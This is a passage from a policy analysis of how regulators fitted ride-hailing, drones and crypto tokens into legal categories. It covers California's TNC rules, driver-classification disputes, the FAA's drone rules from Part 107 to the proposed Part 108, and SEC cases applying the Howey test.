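This does not mean the commission should have capped ride-hailing too, since caps on taxis make passengers wait longer and pay more. Cities could have relaxed those caps when the state let in competitors. But the state, not the cities, controlled the apps, and it had no responsibility for the medallions.

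Other states copied the category. By 2017 nearly all of them had passed laws on TNCs, and most of those laws overrode city rules. In 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, chose to keep the city's fingerprint checks for drivers. Uber and Lyft left and returned a year later, when the Texas legislature replaced local rules with its own.

### The same argument in Europe

Uber also told the CPUC that it was not a transport company, just as Google had not become an energy utility by offering PowerMeter, a tool that showed people their electricity use. The commission replied that Google took no money from PowerMeter's users, whereas Uber collected the fare and kept a share.

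The EU Court of Justice used similar reasoning in December 2017, after a Barcelona taxi association sued over UberPop, a service with unlicensed drivers. EU law would have protected Uber from many national licensing rules if it had only passed on information between drivers and passengers. The court held that Uber did much more, because its drivers would not have offered these rides without the app and Uber had "decisive influence" over the conditions. It set the maximum fare, collected the money, and could exclude drivers for poor conduct or substandard cars. Uber was therefore providing a service in the field of transport, and each EU country could regulate it as such.

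In 2020 the court reached the opposite result for Star Taxi App, a Romanian app that passed bookings to licensed taxi drivers but did not set their fares or control the quality of their cars. So the classification depended on how much the company controlled, not on its use of an app.

California and the EU court both rejected Uber's claim to be only a platform. California then wrote new duties for the business, while the EU court placed Uber in an existing category and left the duties to national law, which in many countries required licensed drivers. Uber had to give up UberPop in much of Europe and work with licensed drivers instead. Passengers there had fewer cheap rides than Californians did, and taxi owners kept more protection.

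### A gap between two insurance policies

On 31 December 2013, a driver in San Francisco hit a mother and her two children on a crossing, killing six-year-old Sofia Liu. He told police that he had been looking for a passenger on UberX. According to *Chapter 389* (Kelly, 2014), a review of the law that followed, Uber said he had not been providing services on its system at the time and refused to pay because he had no passenger. The family sued Uber, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California regulator warns about gaps in ride-sharing insurance* (2014). Uber settled the case in 2015.

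The commission's rule required $1 million of cover while drivers were "providing TNC services", but it left unclear when the service began. A driver's personal insurer might not pay either. Before the commission made the rule, insurers had told it that ordinary car policies exclude carrying passengers for money. The California Department of Insurance's *Insurance and Transportation Network Companies* explained in March 2014 that the exclusions varied. One large insurer excluded any car "available for hire by the public", which could include one whose driver was waiting for a booking, while another excluded only a car in use to carry people or property for a charge. Where a personal policy did pay, it might provide only the legal minimum of $15,000 for one person's injury or death.

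The department divided a driver's time on the app into three periods, and the legislature wrote this division into AB 2293, a law that took effect on 1 July 2015. The amounts below come from the California Department of Insurance's *New insurance rules for ride-share companies and drivers take effect today* (2015).

| Period | What the driver is doing | Minimum liability cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | App on, waiting for a match | $50,000 for one person's injuries, $100,000 for several people's and $30,000 for property, from the company or the driver; plus $200,000 of extra cover from the company |
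| 2 | Match accepted, driving to the passenger | $1 million from the company |
| 3 | Passenger in the car | $1 million from the company |

The law also excluded all three periods from coverage under ordinary personal policies. An insurer can now check the app's records to see which policy applies, and nobody has to decide first whether the driver works for Uber.

The cover for the first period was a compromise. In June 2014 the commission had proposed $1 million from the moment a driver opened the app. The companies were concerned about cost, since a driver could have several apps open or leave one on while running errands. Under the final law, a pedestrian hit by a waiting driver may have access to only about a quarter of the cover that would apply if the driver had accepted a booking a minute earlier. The difference is hard to justify from the pedestrian's point of view, because the injuries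 are the same.

### Did ride-hailing make roads safer?

Insurance pays for crashes but does not show whether ride-hailing causes more of them. Ride-hailing could cause crashes by putting more cars on the road, many of them without passengers between trips, or prevent them by giving drunk people another way home. The two best-known American studies reach opposite conclusions.

Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2020), in *The Cost of Convenience*, used data from 2001 to 2016 to compare changes in fatal crashes in US cities where ride-hailing had arrived with changes in cities it had not yet reached. Deaths and fatal crashes rose by about 3% after it arrived, among pedestrians as well as people in cars. New car registrations, miles driven and traffic delays also rose, which supports the explanation that ride-hailing added traffic. They estimated the cost of the extra deaths at between $5.3 billion and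 $13.2 billion a year.

Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, argued that a launch date is a poor measure of how much people use a service. They instead compared road deaths with confidential Uber data on its monthly activity in each census tract, an area of a few thousand people. They estimated that ride-hailing had reduced total US traffic deaths by 4.0% and alcohol-related ones by 6.1%. The reductions were concentrated at night and at weekends, when people are most likely to drive drunk. They valued the lives saved at $2.3 billion to $5.4 billion a year.

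The second study measures ride-hailing better because it counts activity by neighbourhood. Uber's early business in many cities was very small, and a study based on launch dates treats a city with a few hundred trips a month much like one with a million. Launches also spread in the same years as smartphones, which distract drivers. Barrios, Hochberg and Yi tried to control for this, but they had to use rough proxies. However, counting activity by neighbourhood may miss crashes that drivers have elsewhere while they look for work. On balance, a small reduction in deaths seems somewhat more likely than an increase.

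Neither result is much evidence about the effects of California's rules, because both studies compare more ride-hailing with less, rather than stricter rules with looser ones. The commission was in a better position to study those effects. Its decision required each company to file an annual report of every accident involving its drivers, with the cause and the compensation, but allowed the companies to file these reports confidentially.

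### Who employs the drivers?

In 2013 the commission refused to "meddle into their business model" by making TNCs classify each driver as an employee or a contractor. This immediately complicated its own plans. It wanted TNCs to join a state programme that alerts employers when a driver is convicted or loses a licence, but the programme enrolled only employees. The companies therefore had to check driving records every three months until the state changed the programme.

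The distinction matters much more to the drivers. In California, an employee generally gets the minimum wage, overtime, reimbursement for work expenses, unemployment insurance and compensation for injuries at work, while a contractor gets none of these by default.

In March 2015, two federal judges in San Francisco refused on the same day to rule that Uber and Lyft drivers were contractors. California's test at the time depended mainly on how much control a company had over the work, but also on many other factors. Lyft's drivers chose their own hours and used their own cars, as contractors do, but Lyft gave them instructions and could drop them, as an employer can. Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that a jury would be "handed a square peg and asked to choose between two round holes". In the Uber case, Judge Edward Chen rejected the company's claim that it was only a technology business and held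 that its drivers were presumed to be employees unless Uber proved otherwise.

No jury decided whether the drivers were employees. Lyft settled for $27 million. Uber offered up to $100 million, which Chen rejected as inadequate. An appeals court then strengthened Uber's position by holding that most drivers had signed away their right to sue as a group, and Uber settled for $20 million in 2019. Both companies kept treating drivers as contractors. Private lawsuits can leave a classification open for years because a company with enough money can pay to avoid a ruling.

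California then changed the test. Its Supreme Court adopted a stricter one for wage rules in 2018, and in 2019 the legislature extended it in a law called AB5. A worker is now an employee unless the company proves all of the following:

- The company does not control or direct how the person does the work.
- The work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- The person has an independent trade or business of the same kind.

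The second condition was the hardest for Uber to meet. It would have to show that driving passengers was not its usual business, even though its own legal category defined it as a provider of transport services. In August 2020 a state judge ordered Uber and Lyft to stop treating drivers as contractors. The companies threatened to shut down in California, and an appeals court put the order on hold.

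The companies had meanwhile taken the question to voters, an example of what Pollman and Barry call regulatory entrepreneurship. Uber, Lyft and delivery firms spent over $200 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure that makes app-based drivers contractors as long as the company doesn't set their hours or stop them from working for rivals. In exchange, drivers get some benefits, including accident insurance, help with health costs if they drive enough hours, and guaranteed earnings of 120% of the minimum wage plus a sum per mile. About 59% of voters approved the measure in November 2020.

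A union and several drivers challenged Proposition 22, arguing that the state constitution gives the legislature unlimited power over compensation for workplace injuries, so voters could not exclude drivers from it. A trial judge agreed in 2021, but the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the measure in July 2024. The legislature can amend it only by a seven-eighths vote and only in ways that fit its purpose, so correcting it would be difficult. Lawmakers have instead worked around it with a 2025 law that lets drivers form unions and bargain with the companies while remaining contractors.

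The earnings guarantee applies only from when a driver accepts a trip until it ends, so it leaves out the same waiting time that caused the insurance dispute. Jacobs and Reich, economists at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2019 that waiting made up about a third of drivers' working time. After also counting expenses that the mileage payment did not cover, they estimated that the guarantee was really worth $5.64 an hour. The companies disputed the figure, partly because many drivers wait with several apps open.

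In February 2021 the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that Uber's drivers were "workers", a category in British law between employees and the self-employed. Workers get the minimum wage and paid holiday but no protection against unfair dismissal. The court stressed that Uber set the fares and the contract terms, penalised drivers who turned down too many trips, used passengers' ratings to manage them, and kept them from dealing with passengers directly. It also held that waiting time counted as work when drivers were logged in, in the area where they were licensed, and willing to accept trips. But it said waiting time might not count if drivers were also waiting for a rival's bookings. Uber then gave its roughly 70,000 British drivers holiday pay and a minimum wage, but it applied the minimum wage only from the time a driver accepted a trip.

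The British ruling shows that a middle category can make a decision easier, since the court did not have to choose between giving drivers full employment rights and giving them none. The ruling still came more than five years after the first claims in 2015, and drivers and Uber kept arguing about which hours counted as working time.

### The EU's deadline in December 2026

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, shifts the burden of proof to companies by presuming that anyone whose work a platform controls is an employee unless the company proves otherwise (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The European Commission estimates that one in five of the EU's platform workers is wrongly classified as self-employed.

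The Commission's first draft, from 2021, listed five signs of control and applied the presumption if a platform showed two of them. Governments could not agree on the list, and the final text leaves the meaning of control to national law and practice, within the limits set by EU case law. Drivers who do the same work for the same app in different countries may therefore still be classified differently.

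Other parts of the directive don't depend on the answer. For example, only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone, and this rule also covers self-employed people who work through platforms. This helps drivers, whose disputes over status can outlast their time in the job.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. According to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft law. Unions warn that some governments plan to use the new law to weaken protections workers already have (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*).

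The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for the delay, as in 2025, when it ordered Germany to pay €34 million over a late law on whistle-blowers. But a directive generally gives people no rights against a private company until their country passes a law to carry it out, so most drivers in the EU must still rely on the national rules that the directive was supposed to improve.

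## How were drones regulated once the law called them aircraft?

Drone operators had a harder time than ride-hailing companies arguing that no existing legal category described them, because US law defines an aircraft as any "contrivance" invented, designed or used for flying. The version of the definition that Congress passed in 1958 expressly covered machines that had not yet been invented. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore had authority over drones before they were on sale. Drone operators also had a long list of duties, most of them written for aircraft with a pilot on board.

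Some of these duties made no sense for a small drone. An aircraft flying in daytime had to carry enough fuel to fly for 30 minutes past its destination, which was longer than many battery-powered drones could stay up. In most places, it also had to stay at least 500 feet above the ground, although a drone is less likely to meet other aircraft below that height. The most troublesome duty was a 1968 rule that requires pilots to "see and avoid" other aircraft. The FAA interprets it as requiring pilots to look out from inside a moving aircraft, so someone flying a drone from the ground can't comply.

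The pilot licensing rules also suited drones poorly. A commercial licence required 250 hours of flying time, but in *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), the FAA acknowledged that much of the training for crewed aircraft was no use to drone pilots. That training also didn't prepare them for problems specific to drones, such as losing the radio link.

### The 2007 notice and the Pirker case

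The FAA set out its policy in a notice called *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007). Nobody could fly a drone in US airspace without specific authority, and the type of authority depended on who was flying:

- Government bodies applied for a certificate covering a particular operation. The FAA had issued more than 50 of these in two years.
- Businesses needed an airworthiness certificate, as they would for any other aircraft. The FAA was issuing only experimental ones, which did not allow flying for payment, and it had issued five.
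- Hobbyists could rely on voluntary guidance from 1981, which advised them to stay below 400 feet and away from places such as schools and hospitals.

In the FAA's view, a hobbyist could photograph a roof for fun, but a roofing company could not pay for the same picture. The agency knew that some companies were flying drones under the hobby guidance and told them it did not apply to them. It also said it would study a separate category for small, slow drones that stay within the operator's sight, which it introduced nine years later.

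The notice was guidance, so the FAA relied on a binding rule against operating an aircraft carelessly or recklessly when it pursued the drone pilot Raphael Pirker. Pirker had flown a small drone around the University of Virginia in October 2011, filming the campus for pay. The FAA alleged that he flew it through a tunnel with moving traffic, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person who had to dodge. In 2013 it ordered him to pay $10,000.

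An administrative judge, Patrick Geraghty, dismissed the FAA's case against Pirker in March 2014. He held that the FAA had always treated model aircraft separately, and that its new reading would subject anyone flying a paper aeroplane to the aviation rules. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears appeals in such cases, reversed him that November in *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014). It found that the definition of aircraft makes no exception for models or unmanned aircraft. If the result was too broad, the FAA could grant exemptions or decline to prosecute. The NTSB sent the case back for a hearing on whether the flight had been reckless, but Pirker settled in January 2015 for $1,100 without admitting wrongdoing.

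The NTSB's ruling was narrower than the publicity suggested. The old definition of aircraft worked well for the one rule at issue, because a duty not to endanger people suits a drone as well as an airliner. The NTSB did not decide whether the FAA could ban businesses from flying drones by publishing a notice, and it did not need to consider how a drone could meet the rules on fuel or "see and avoid". Congress had defined an unmanned aircraft as a type of aircraft by early 2012, so the classification was hardly in doubt for later flights, but businesses still lacked a realistic way to comply with the rules.

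### Exemptions under section 333

In Section 333 of the same 2012 law, Congress had provided a temporary way around the problem. It let the Department of Transportation, which oversees the FAA, decide that certain drones could fly safely without an airworthiness certificate before the full rules were ready. The department had to consider such factors as a drone's size, weight and speed, and whether it would stay in sight and away from airports and populated areas.

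The FAA began granting exemptions under section 333 in September 2014. Each applicant described the planned flights, listed the rules it wanted relief from and explained why the exemption would not reduce safety. A typical exemption allowed daytime flights at low altitude, within the operator's sight and away from people and airports. But section 333 did not let the FAA waive the requirement for a pilot's licence, so a wedding photographer who wanted to use a camera drone weighing a few pounds had to learn to fly a crewed aircraft or hire someone who could.

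At first the FAA took up to 215 days to process an application for an exemption. As requests piled up, it gave most of them to contractors with a checklist and approved any that closely resembled an earlier grant. It issued 34 exemptions in March 2015 and 314 in May. The agency's list, *Section 333 Authorizations Granted*, contains 5,541 entries, including wedding photographers, roof inspectors and General Electric's research arm.

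By then the exemptions amounted to a standard rule that each business had to request separately, often through a lawyer. They still served those businesses much better than the 2007 policy had, but they were less useful for supervision. *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA did not check whether operators understood the conditions of their exemptions or could meet them. One man flew a mile from a major airport when his exemption required him to stay five nautical miles away, and explained that he had not read and understood it.

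The auditors also found that the FAA did not notify its local offices when it approved operators in their areas. The only address it had for an operator was often that of the lawyer who had filed the application. One operator flew in 12 places across six states in a month. By April 2016 the FAA had started 30 enforcement actions over drones and collected $22,805, while sending at least 625 educational letters. The main advantage of granting an exemption over simply waiting is that the regulator can attach conditions, and much of that advantage is lost if nobody checks whether operators follow them.

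### Part 107

The FAA proposed a general rule for small drones in February 2015, and it took effect in August 2016 as Part 107 of the aviation regulations. Small drones remained aircraft, but Part 107 replaced the general flight rules with a set written for them. In effect, the FAA created a new category inside the old one. The main limits were:

- The drone must weigh less than 55 pounds, including anything it carries.
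- The pilot, or an observer working with the pilot, must be able to see it without binoculars or a camera.
- It must stay within 400 feet of the ground, or of a structure if it flies higher, and below 100 miles per hour.
- It must fly in daylight or twilight, and not over people who aren't involved in the flight.
- It must give way to all other aircraft.

The pilot has to be at least 16, pass a written test and go through security vetting, which the FAA expected to cost about $150 in all. Nobody has to certify the drone as airworthy, but the pilot must inspect it before each flight. The pilot must report any accident that causes serious injury or at least $500 of property damage.

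The FAA received more than 4,600 comments on its proposal. A coalition of airline pilots' associations opposed starting with low-risk flights and wanted a framework that could eventually handle remotely piloted aircraft the size of airliners. Amazon and several farm groups objected because the rule left out long-distance flights. The FAA went ahead with the low-risk flights, reasoning that they should not have to wait for answers about the difficult ones.

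The FAA allowed waivers from most of its limits on drones if an operator could show that a particular flight would be safe, and it described these waivers as a bridge to later rules. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center suggested setting regular deadlines for those rules, but the FAA responded to calls for a timetable by pointing to its existing plans.

Businesses with exemptions could switch to Part 107 or keep using their exemptions until they expired, so none had to stop flying when the rule took effect. Congress replaced section 333 with a similar power in 2018.

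### Registration and remote identification

Part 107 left out most hobbyists. In 2012 Congress had barred the FAA from making new rules about model aircraft that people flew for fun under a national organisation's safety guidelines. The FAA saw no safety reason to treat hobbyists differently, and wrote in 2016 that it had no data showing that flying for recreation makes a flight safer.

Reported drone sightings, mostly from pilots, rose from 238 in 2014 to more than 1,100 in 2015. The FAA had not verified these reports, and it often could not find out who was flying the drones. In December 2015 it began requiring owners of drones weighing more than about half a pound to register online, pay $5 and mark the drone with a number. It received more than 500,000 registrations in the first year.

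John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued over the registration requirement. The FAA argued that the law had always required owners to register aircraft, that model aircraft were aircraft, and that it was only starting to enforce an old duty. In May 2017 the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *Taylor v. Huerta*. The FAA had won the dispute over the word "aircraft" in Pirker's case, but the court found that the agency had now created a new registration scheme with new penalties. That scheme was a rule about model aircraft, which Congress had forbidden the FAA to issue.

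Congress restored registration in December 2017, about seven months after the FAA lost in court, and repealed the special protection for hobbyists in 2018. Congress never gave the FCC similar help after courts struck down its broadband rules.

A registration number on a drone is useful only to someone who can read it, a weakness that proposals to register AI agents will also have to deal with. In September 2017 a hobbyist's drone, flying well out of his sight, hit an Army helicopter near New York. The helicopter landed safely with part of the drone lodged in it. Investigators found the owner through a serial number on the wreckage and the manufacturer's sales records, which they could not have done if the drone had only come close.

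The FAA made remote identification a binding rule in January 2021. Most drones that need registration must now broadcast an identifying number along with their position, height and speed. Newer models also broadcast the controller's location. People nearby can pick up the signal on a phone, but only the authorities can match the number to a name. Owners of older drones can attach a separate transmitter or fly at approved sites.

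Tyler Brennan, who ran a drone-racing shop, argued that the FAA's rule requiring drones to broadcast their identity and location was constant surveillance without a warrant. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in July 2022, holding that people flying drones outdoors generally can't expect their location to stay private during the flight. The court left open later challenges to how the government uses the data in particular cases. The FAA then held off enforcement until March 2024, more than eight years after the registration rule, partly because add-on transmitters were scarce.

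### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

The FAA required pilots to keep their drones in sight, as a substitute for looking out of a cockpit. This ruled out many of the most valuable uses, such as delivering parcels or inspecting a long pipeline without moving the crew along it. A pilot who can't see the drone can't see a helicopter approaching it either, and the FAA had no general standard for equipment that could detect other aircraft instead. So each operator had to make its own case for a waiver.

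The FAA deliberately said little about what evidence it wanted, so that it could consider technology that did not exist yet. NetMoby, a company that commented on Part 107, had warned that the agency would be overwhelmed with requests if it didn't set specific standards. Years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA had given applicants a video and a list of questions but no clear guidance on how it reviewed their requests.

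Part 107 does not allow a waiver for carrying other people's goods for pay beyond the pilot's sight, so delivery companies had to qualify as air carriers under rules written for small charter airlines. They then had to seek exemptions from the rules that didn't fit, much as photographers had in 2014.

DroneLife (2025), citing an inspector general's audit, reported that approvals for flights beyond the pilot's sight rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. This improved access, but with so many approvals, a general rule could probably cover many of the requests.

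The FAA published the proposed rule, called Part 108, on 7 August 2025, nearly 11 months after Congress's deadline. It would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying no higher than 400 feet. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet technical standards the FAA has accepted. The operating company would be mainly responsible, instead of an individual licensed pilot. Operators would need a permit for lower-risk work and a certificate for larger or riskier operations.

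The hardest dispute is over who gives way. Small drones must currently yield to all other aircraft. The proposal, as described in Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026), would sometimes require a crewed aircraft that isn't electronically broadcasting its position to yield to a drone. Crewed aircraft would be exempt when arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, and over the most densely populated areas.

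The case for the change is that a drone can easily avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position, and the transmitters are much cheaper than equipment that detects silent aircraft. But the pilot of an old aeroplane without a transmitter would have to give way to something small and hard to spot. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, wants right of way to keep depending on how manoeuvrable each aircraft is, and wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, whatever equipment they carry. The association's position seems the better starting point on safety grounds, since the drone operator is adding the risk and has the most to gain from the flight, but it would make drone services more expensive, and possibly unviable in some places.

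A June 2025 executive order called for a final rule within 240 days, or by early February 2026. The FAA missed that date after reopening public comments on right of way in January. On 10 July, the rule went to the White House office that reviews regulations. The FAA also missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026. The rule was still under review the next morning, according to Ryan's *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). As with the FDA's e-cigarette deadlines, nothing happens to the agency or the industry when such a date passes, and operators keep applying for waivers.

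### The EU's three categories

The EU took longer to write common rules. Until the end of 2020, each country set its own rules for drones under 150 kilograms. The EU rules classify flights by risk, whether the operator is a hobbyist or a business.

| EU category | Typical flights | What the operator needs | Closest US route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Drone under 25 kg, in sight, up to 120 metres high, not over crowds | No permission for the flight; registration and an online test for most drones | Part 107 |
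| Specific | Riskier flights, such as those beyond the pilot's sight | Approval after a risk assessment, or a declaration for some standard flights | Waiver from Part 107 |
| Certified | Carrying passengers, or flying large drones over crowds | Certificates for the drone and the operator, and in some cases a licensed pilot | Ordinary aircraft certification |

The limits of the open category are almost the same as those of Part 107, since 25 kilograms is about 55 pounds and 120 metres is about 400 feet. The important difference is in the specific category, where operators use a published method to estimate how likely the drone is to hit people on the ground or another aircraft. The result determines which safeguards the drone needs. American applicants have had to guess much more about what would satisfy the regulator.

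Since 2024, European operators have also been able to make certain flights beyond the pilot's sight by filing a declaration, as long as they control the ground below, stay in sparsely populated areas and post observers to watch the sky. A national authority must still approve the operator's plans for most other flights in this category, though the EU has made getting that permission more predictable.

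It is hard to say which system is safer. In the United States, GAO's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* found in 2018 that the FAA lacked reliable information about the extent of unsafe flying.

### Did the FAA learn from its exemptions?

An exemption lets a regulator watch a product in use before writing permanent rules. The FAA said in 2016 that its experience with exemptions, along with public comments, helped it design Part 107. According to a law firm's summary on JD Supra (2016), the rule largely followed the exemptions' conditions.

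The resemblance between the exemptions and the final rule is weak evidence that the FAA learned from the exemptions, because it published its proposal only five months after the first ones and before it began granting them in large numbers. The proposal already contained the weight limit, the line-of-sight requirement, the speed limit and the written test, and the idea of a line-of-sight category goes back at least to the 2007 notice. The FAA probably wrote the exemptions and the rule from the same set of ideas. In the final rule, it lowered the proposed ceiling from 500 feet to 400, which matched the exemptions but also the 1981 hobby guidance, and added waivers in response to comments.

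The FAA was also poorly organized to learn from drone flights. Exemption holders had to send monthly reports to its air traffic branch, which shared them with the safety branch only on request. For four months, one operator's reports showed night flights that its exemption prohibited, but nobody acted until an inspector investigating a complaint asked for the reports. The 2016 audit recommended coordinating the FAA's separate drone databases, and the agency promised to do so by March 2018. In 2025 auditors were still telling it to put its data on flights beyond the pilot's sight in one searchable place, according to Mary Scott Nabers' *FAA plots course to integrate advanced drone technology into air network*.

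Night flying is the best example of waivers leading to a rule. It was by far the most common subject of waivers in the early years of Part 107, and the FAA set much the same conditions each time. In 2021 the FAA cited its experience with those waivers when it allowed night flights without one, provided the pilot had updated training and the drone carried a light visible from three miles away. Thousands of similar waivers were enough to settle the question because it was narrow.

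Flights beyond the pilot's sight are harder to regulate, so the FAA set up trials with state, local and tribal governments, an arrangement close to a regulatory sandbox. An audit of the first programme, which ended in 2020, found that problems with planning and data requirements had held it back, HSToday reported. Its successor, BEYOND, recorded 70,563 flights by 2024, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. More than 48,000 of them went beyond the pilot's sight. The Department of Transportation says the data informed Part 108.

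That may well be true of the proposal's technical requirements, but the trials probably contributed little to the dispute over right of way, because drones flying under waivers have generally had to give way to everyone else. Those flights could show how reliably a drone avoids an aeroplane, but not how reliably an aeroplane's pilot would notice and avoid a drone.

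## What happened when the status of crypto tokens was decided case by case?

The FAA could rely on a definition of "aircraft" that plainly covered drones. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, also had a broad definition of "security". But whether that definition covers a crypto token depends on how someone sells it and what they promise buyers, so some sales of a token can be securities sales while others are not.

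Unless it qualifies for an exemption, a company that sells a security to the public must register the sale with the SEC and publish audited accounts and a description of the risks. Exchanges and brokers that handle securities must register too, and brokers must keep customers' assets apart from their own. A token that isn't a security is usually a commodity. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a much smaller agency, supervises futures and similar contracts based on commodities. Where people buy and sell the commodity itself, the CFTC can do little except pursue fraud and manipulation.

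### The Howey test and one token sale

The legal definition of a security includes stocks, bonds and "investment contracts", a term the statute doesn't define. The Supreme Court defined it in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* in 1946. The Howey company sold strips of a Florida citrus grove to buyers who had no wish to farm. Most of them also signed a contract for a related firm to tend the trees, sell the fruit and pay them a share of the profits. The Court held that the company was selling investment contracts, not just land.

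Under the resulting Howey test, an investment contract exists when somebody invests money in a common enterprise and reasonably expects profits from the efforts of others. Kik, a Canadian messaging company, is a good example of how this applies to tokens. In 2017 it raised nearly $100 million by selling a token called Kin, about half of it from the public, and in 2020 a federal judge in New York went through the elements:

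- Investment of money: buyers in the public sale paid in ether, another crypto token. Kik didn't dispute this element.
- Common enterprise: Kik pooled the money and spent it on its business, including the network where people would use Kin. All the buyers would gain or lose together as the price moved.
- Expectation of profit: Kik's chief executive told audiences that the supply of Kin was limited, so its price would rise with demand. Kik argued that people bought Kin to spend, but there was almost nothing to spend it on yet.
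- Efforts of others: demand depended on Kik, which had promised to build Kin into its messaging app and reward other developers for using it.

The judge ruled for the SEC, and Kik paid a $5 million penalty. The result could have been different if buyers had mainly wanted to use Kin, Kik's token. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that shares in a housing co-operative were not securities, although the co-operative called them "stock", because people bought them to get a flat.

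### Report, speech and framework

In a July 2017 report on The DAO, the SEC first explained how it would apply the Howey test to tokens. The DAO, an investment fund run by software, had sold tokens in 2016 for ether worth about $150 million. Holders could vote on which projects to fund and would share any profits. A hacker then took about a third of the ether. The SEC concluded that the tokens were securities because holders depended on the founders and on the "curators" who vetted proposals, and their votes gave them little control. The SEC did not sue anybody. Its report was a warning of the kind that Wu defends and that Cortez would accept only as a first step.

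Token sales kept growing after the report. Kik held its public sale less than two months later and excluded Canadians because Ontario's regulator had told it that securities law would apply.

In June 2018 William Hinman, who ran the SEC division that reviews companies' disclosures, said in a speech that current sales of ether were not securities transactions. He reasoned that a token can be sold at first as part of an investment contract but no longer be part of one once its network becomes "sufficiently decentralized", meaning that buyers no longer rely on a particular group to make it succeed. The speech moved markets, but Hinman was giving his own view, as the SEC later insisted in court. Internal emails released in 2023 showed that a senior colleague had warned him that his long list of factors for judging tokens might cause more confusion.

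SEC staff turned these ideas into a written framework in April 2019. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner who favoured clearer rules, counted 38 considerations in it, many with several sub-points. The staff did not specify how much weight each consideration had, and the framework did not bind the Commission because it was a staff document.

### Ripple, Terraform and Coinbase

The SEC sued the payments company Ripple in December 2020 over sales of its token XRP going back to 2013. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres ruled that Ripple's $728.9 million in direct sales to institutions such as hedge funds were investment contracts, because the buyers knew they were paying Ripple and had heard how it planned to increase XRP's value. She ruled that Ripple's $757.6 million in sales on exchanges were not investment contracts, because buyers there could not tell whether their money went to Ripple or to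 another holder.

The Ripple ruling gave professional investors more protection than members of the public, which is odd for a law that exists largely to protect people who can't investigate an investment for themselves. Still, it was not an unreasonable reading of the Howey test, because Ripple sold less than 1% of the XRP that changed hands.

Less than three weeks later Jed Rakoff, another judge in the same courthouse, rejected the distinction in a case concerning Terraform Labs, whose tokens had lost about $40 billion in value in May 2022. He held that the Howey test does not depend on whether somebody bought from the company or on an exchange. Terraform had told the public that its work would make the tokens more valuable, and buyers on exchanges had as much reason to believe it as people who bought from the company.

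An appeals court could have settled the disagreement. The best opportunity was the case the SEC brought in June 2023 against Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, accusing it of running an unregistered securities exchange. In March 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla let most of the case proceed, and in January 2025 she allowed Coinbase to seek an early appeal on how the Howey test applies to trading on an exchange. But the administration changed that month, and the SEC dropped the case in February. Ripple and the SEC abandoned their own appeals in August, leaving Ripple with a $125 million penalty.

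Case-by-case enforcement depends on someone pursuing a dispute to a judgment that binds other courts. Uber and Lyft prevented such a judgment in their drivers' lawsuits by settling. In crypto, the regulator also prevented one, after changing its view of the law.

### The five classes

On 17 March 2026 the SEC and CFTC published an official interpretation of the law, *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets*. It replaced the 2019 staff framework and sorted tokens into five classes.

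| Class | What it is | Example | Is the token itself a security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital commodity | Gets its value from a working network and from supply and demand | Bitcoin, ether, XRP | No |
| Digital collectible | Made to be collected or used, such as art, game items and "meme coins" | CryptoPunks | No |
| Digital tool | Does a practical job, such as serving as a ticket or membership | Ethereum Name Service domain names | No |
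| Stablecoin | Designed to hold a steady value against something such as the dollar | A token redeemable for one dollar | Depends on its design and issuer |
| Digital security | An ordinary security recorded on a blockchain | A company share in token form | Yes |

The agencies acknowledge that some tokens will fit several classes or none.

A token in one of the first three classes can still become part of an investment contract if the issuer persuades people to invest by promising essential managerial work from which they could reasonably expect a profit. The issuer or somebody acting for it must make the promise before or during the sale, so a fan's prediction on social media doesn't count. A detailed plan with milestones, staff and funding is likely to create an investment contract, while a vague promise probably won't.

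A token stops being part of an investment contract when buyers can no longer reasonably connect it to the issuer's promises. This can happen because the issuer has kept those promises, has widely announced that it is giving up on them, or has been silent for a long time. Until then, resales on an exchange can also be securities transactions. An issuer that gives up can still face claims for misleading buyers or for failing to register the original sale.

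Kik's 2017 sale would probably still be an investment contract on this reading, because Kik described in some detail what it would build. Once Kik had built those things and said so publicly, other people could trade Kin without involving securities law. Hinman had reached a similar result by looking at how decentralized a network was, but decentralization is hard to measure, and a court can more easily check an issuer's promises.

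The weakness is that issuers can respond by promising less. The agencies encourage them to publish clear plans and timelines, but an issuer that does so takes on duties under securities law that a rival may avoid by relying only on excitement to sell its token. The rival's buyers would know less about their token and have fewer rights. Fraud law still covers lies, but it is hard to prove that a vague slogan is false.

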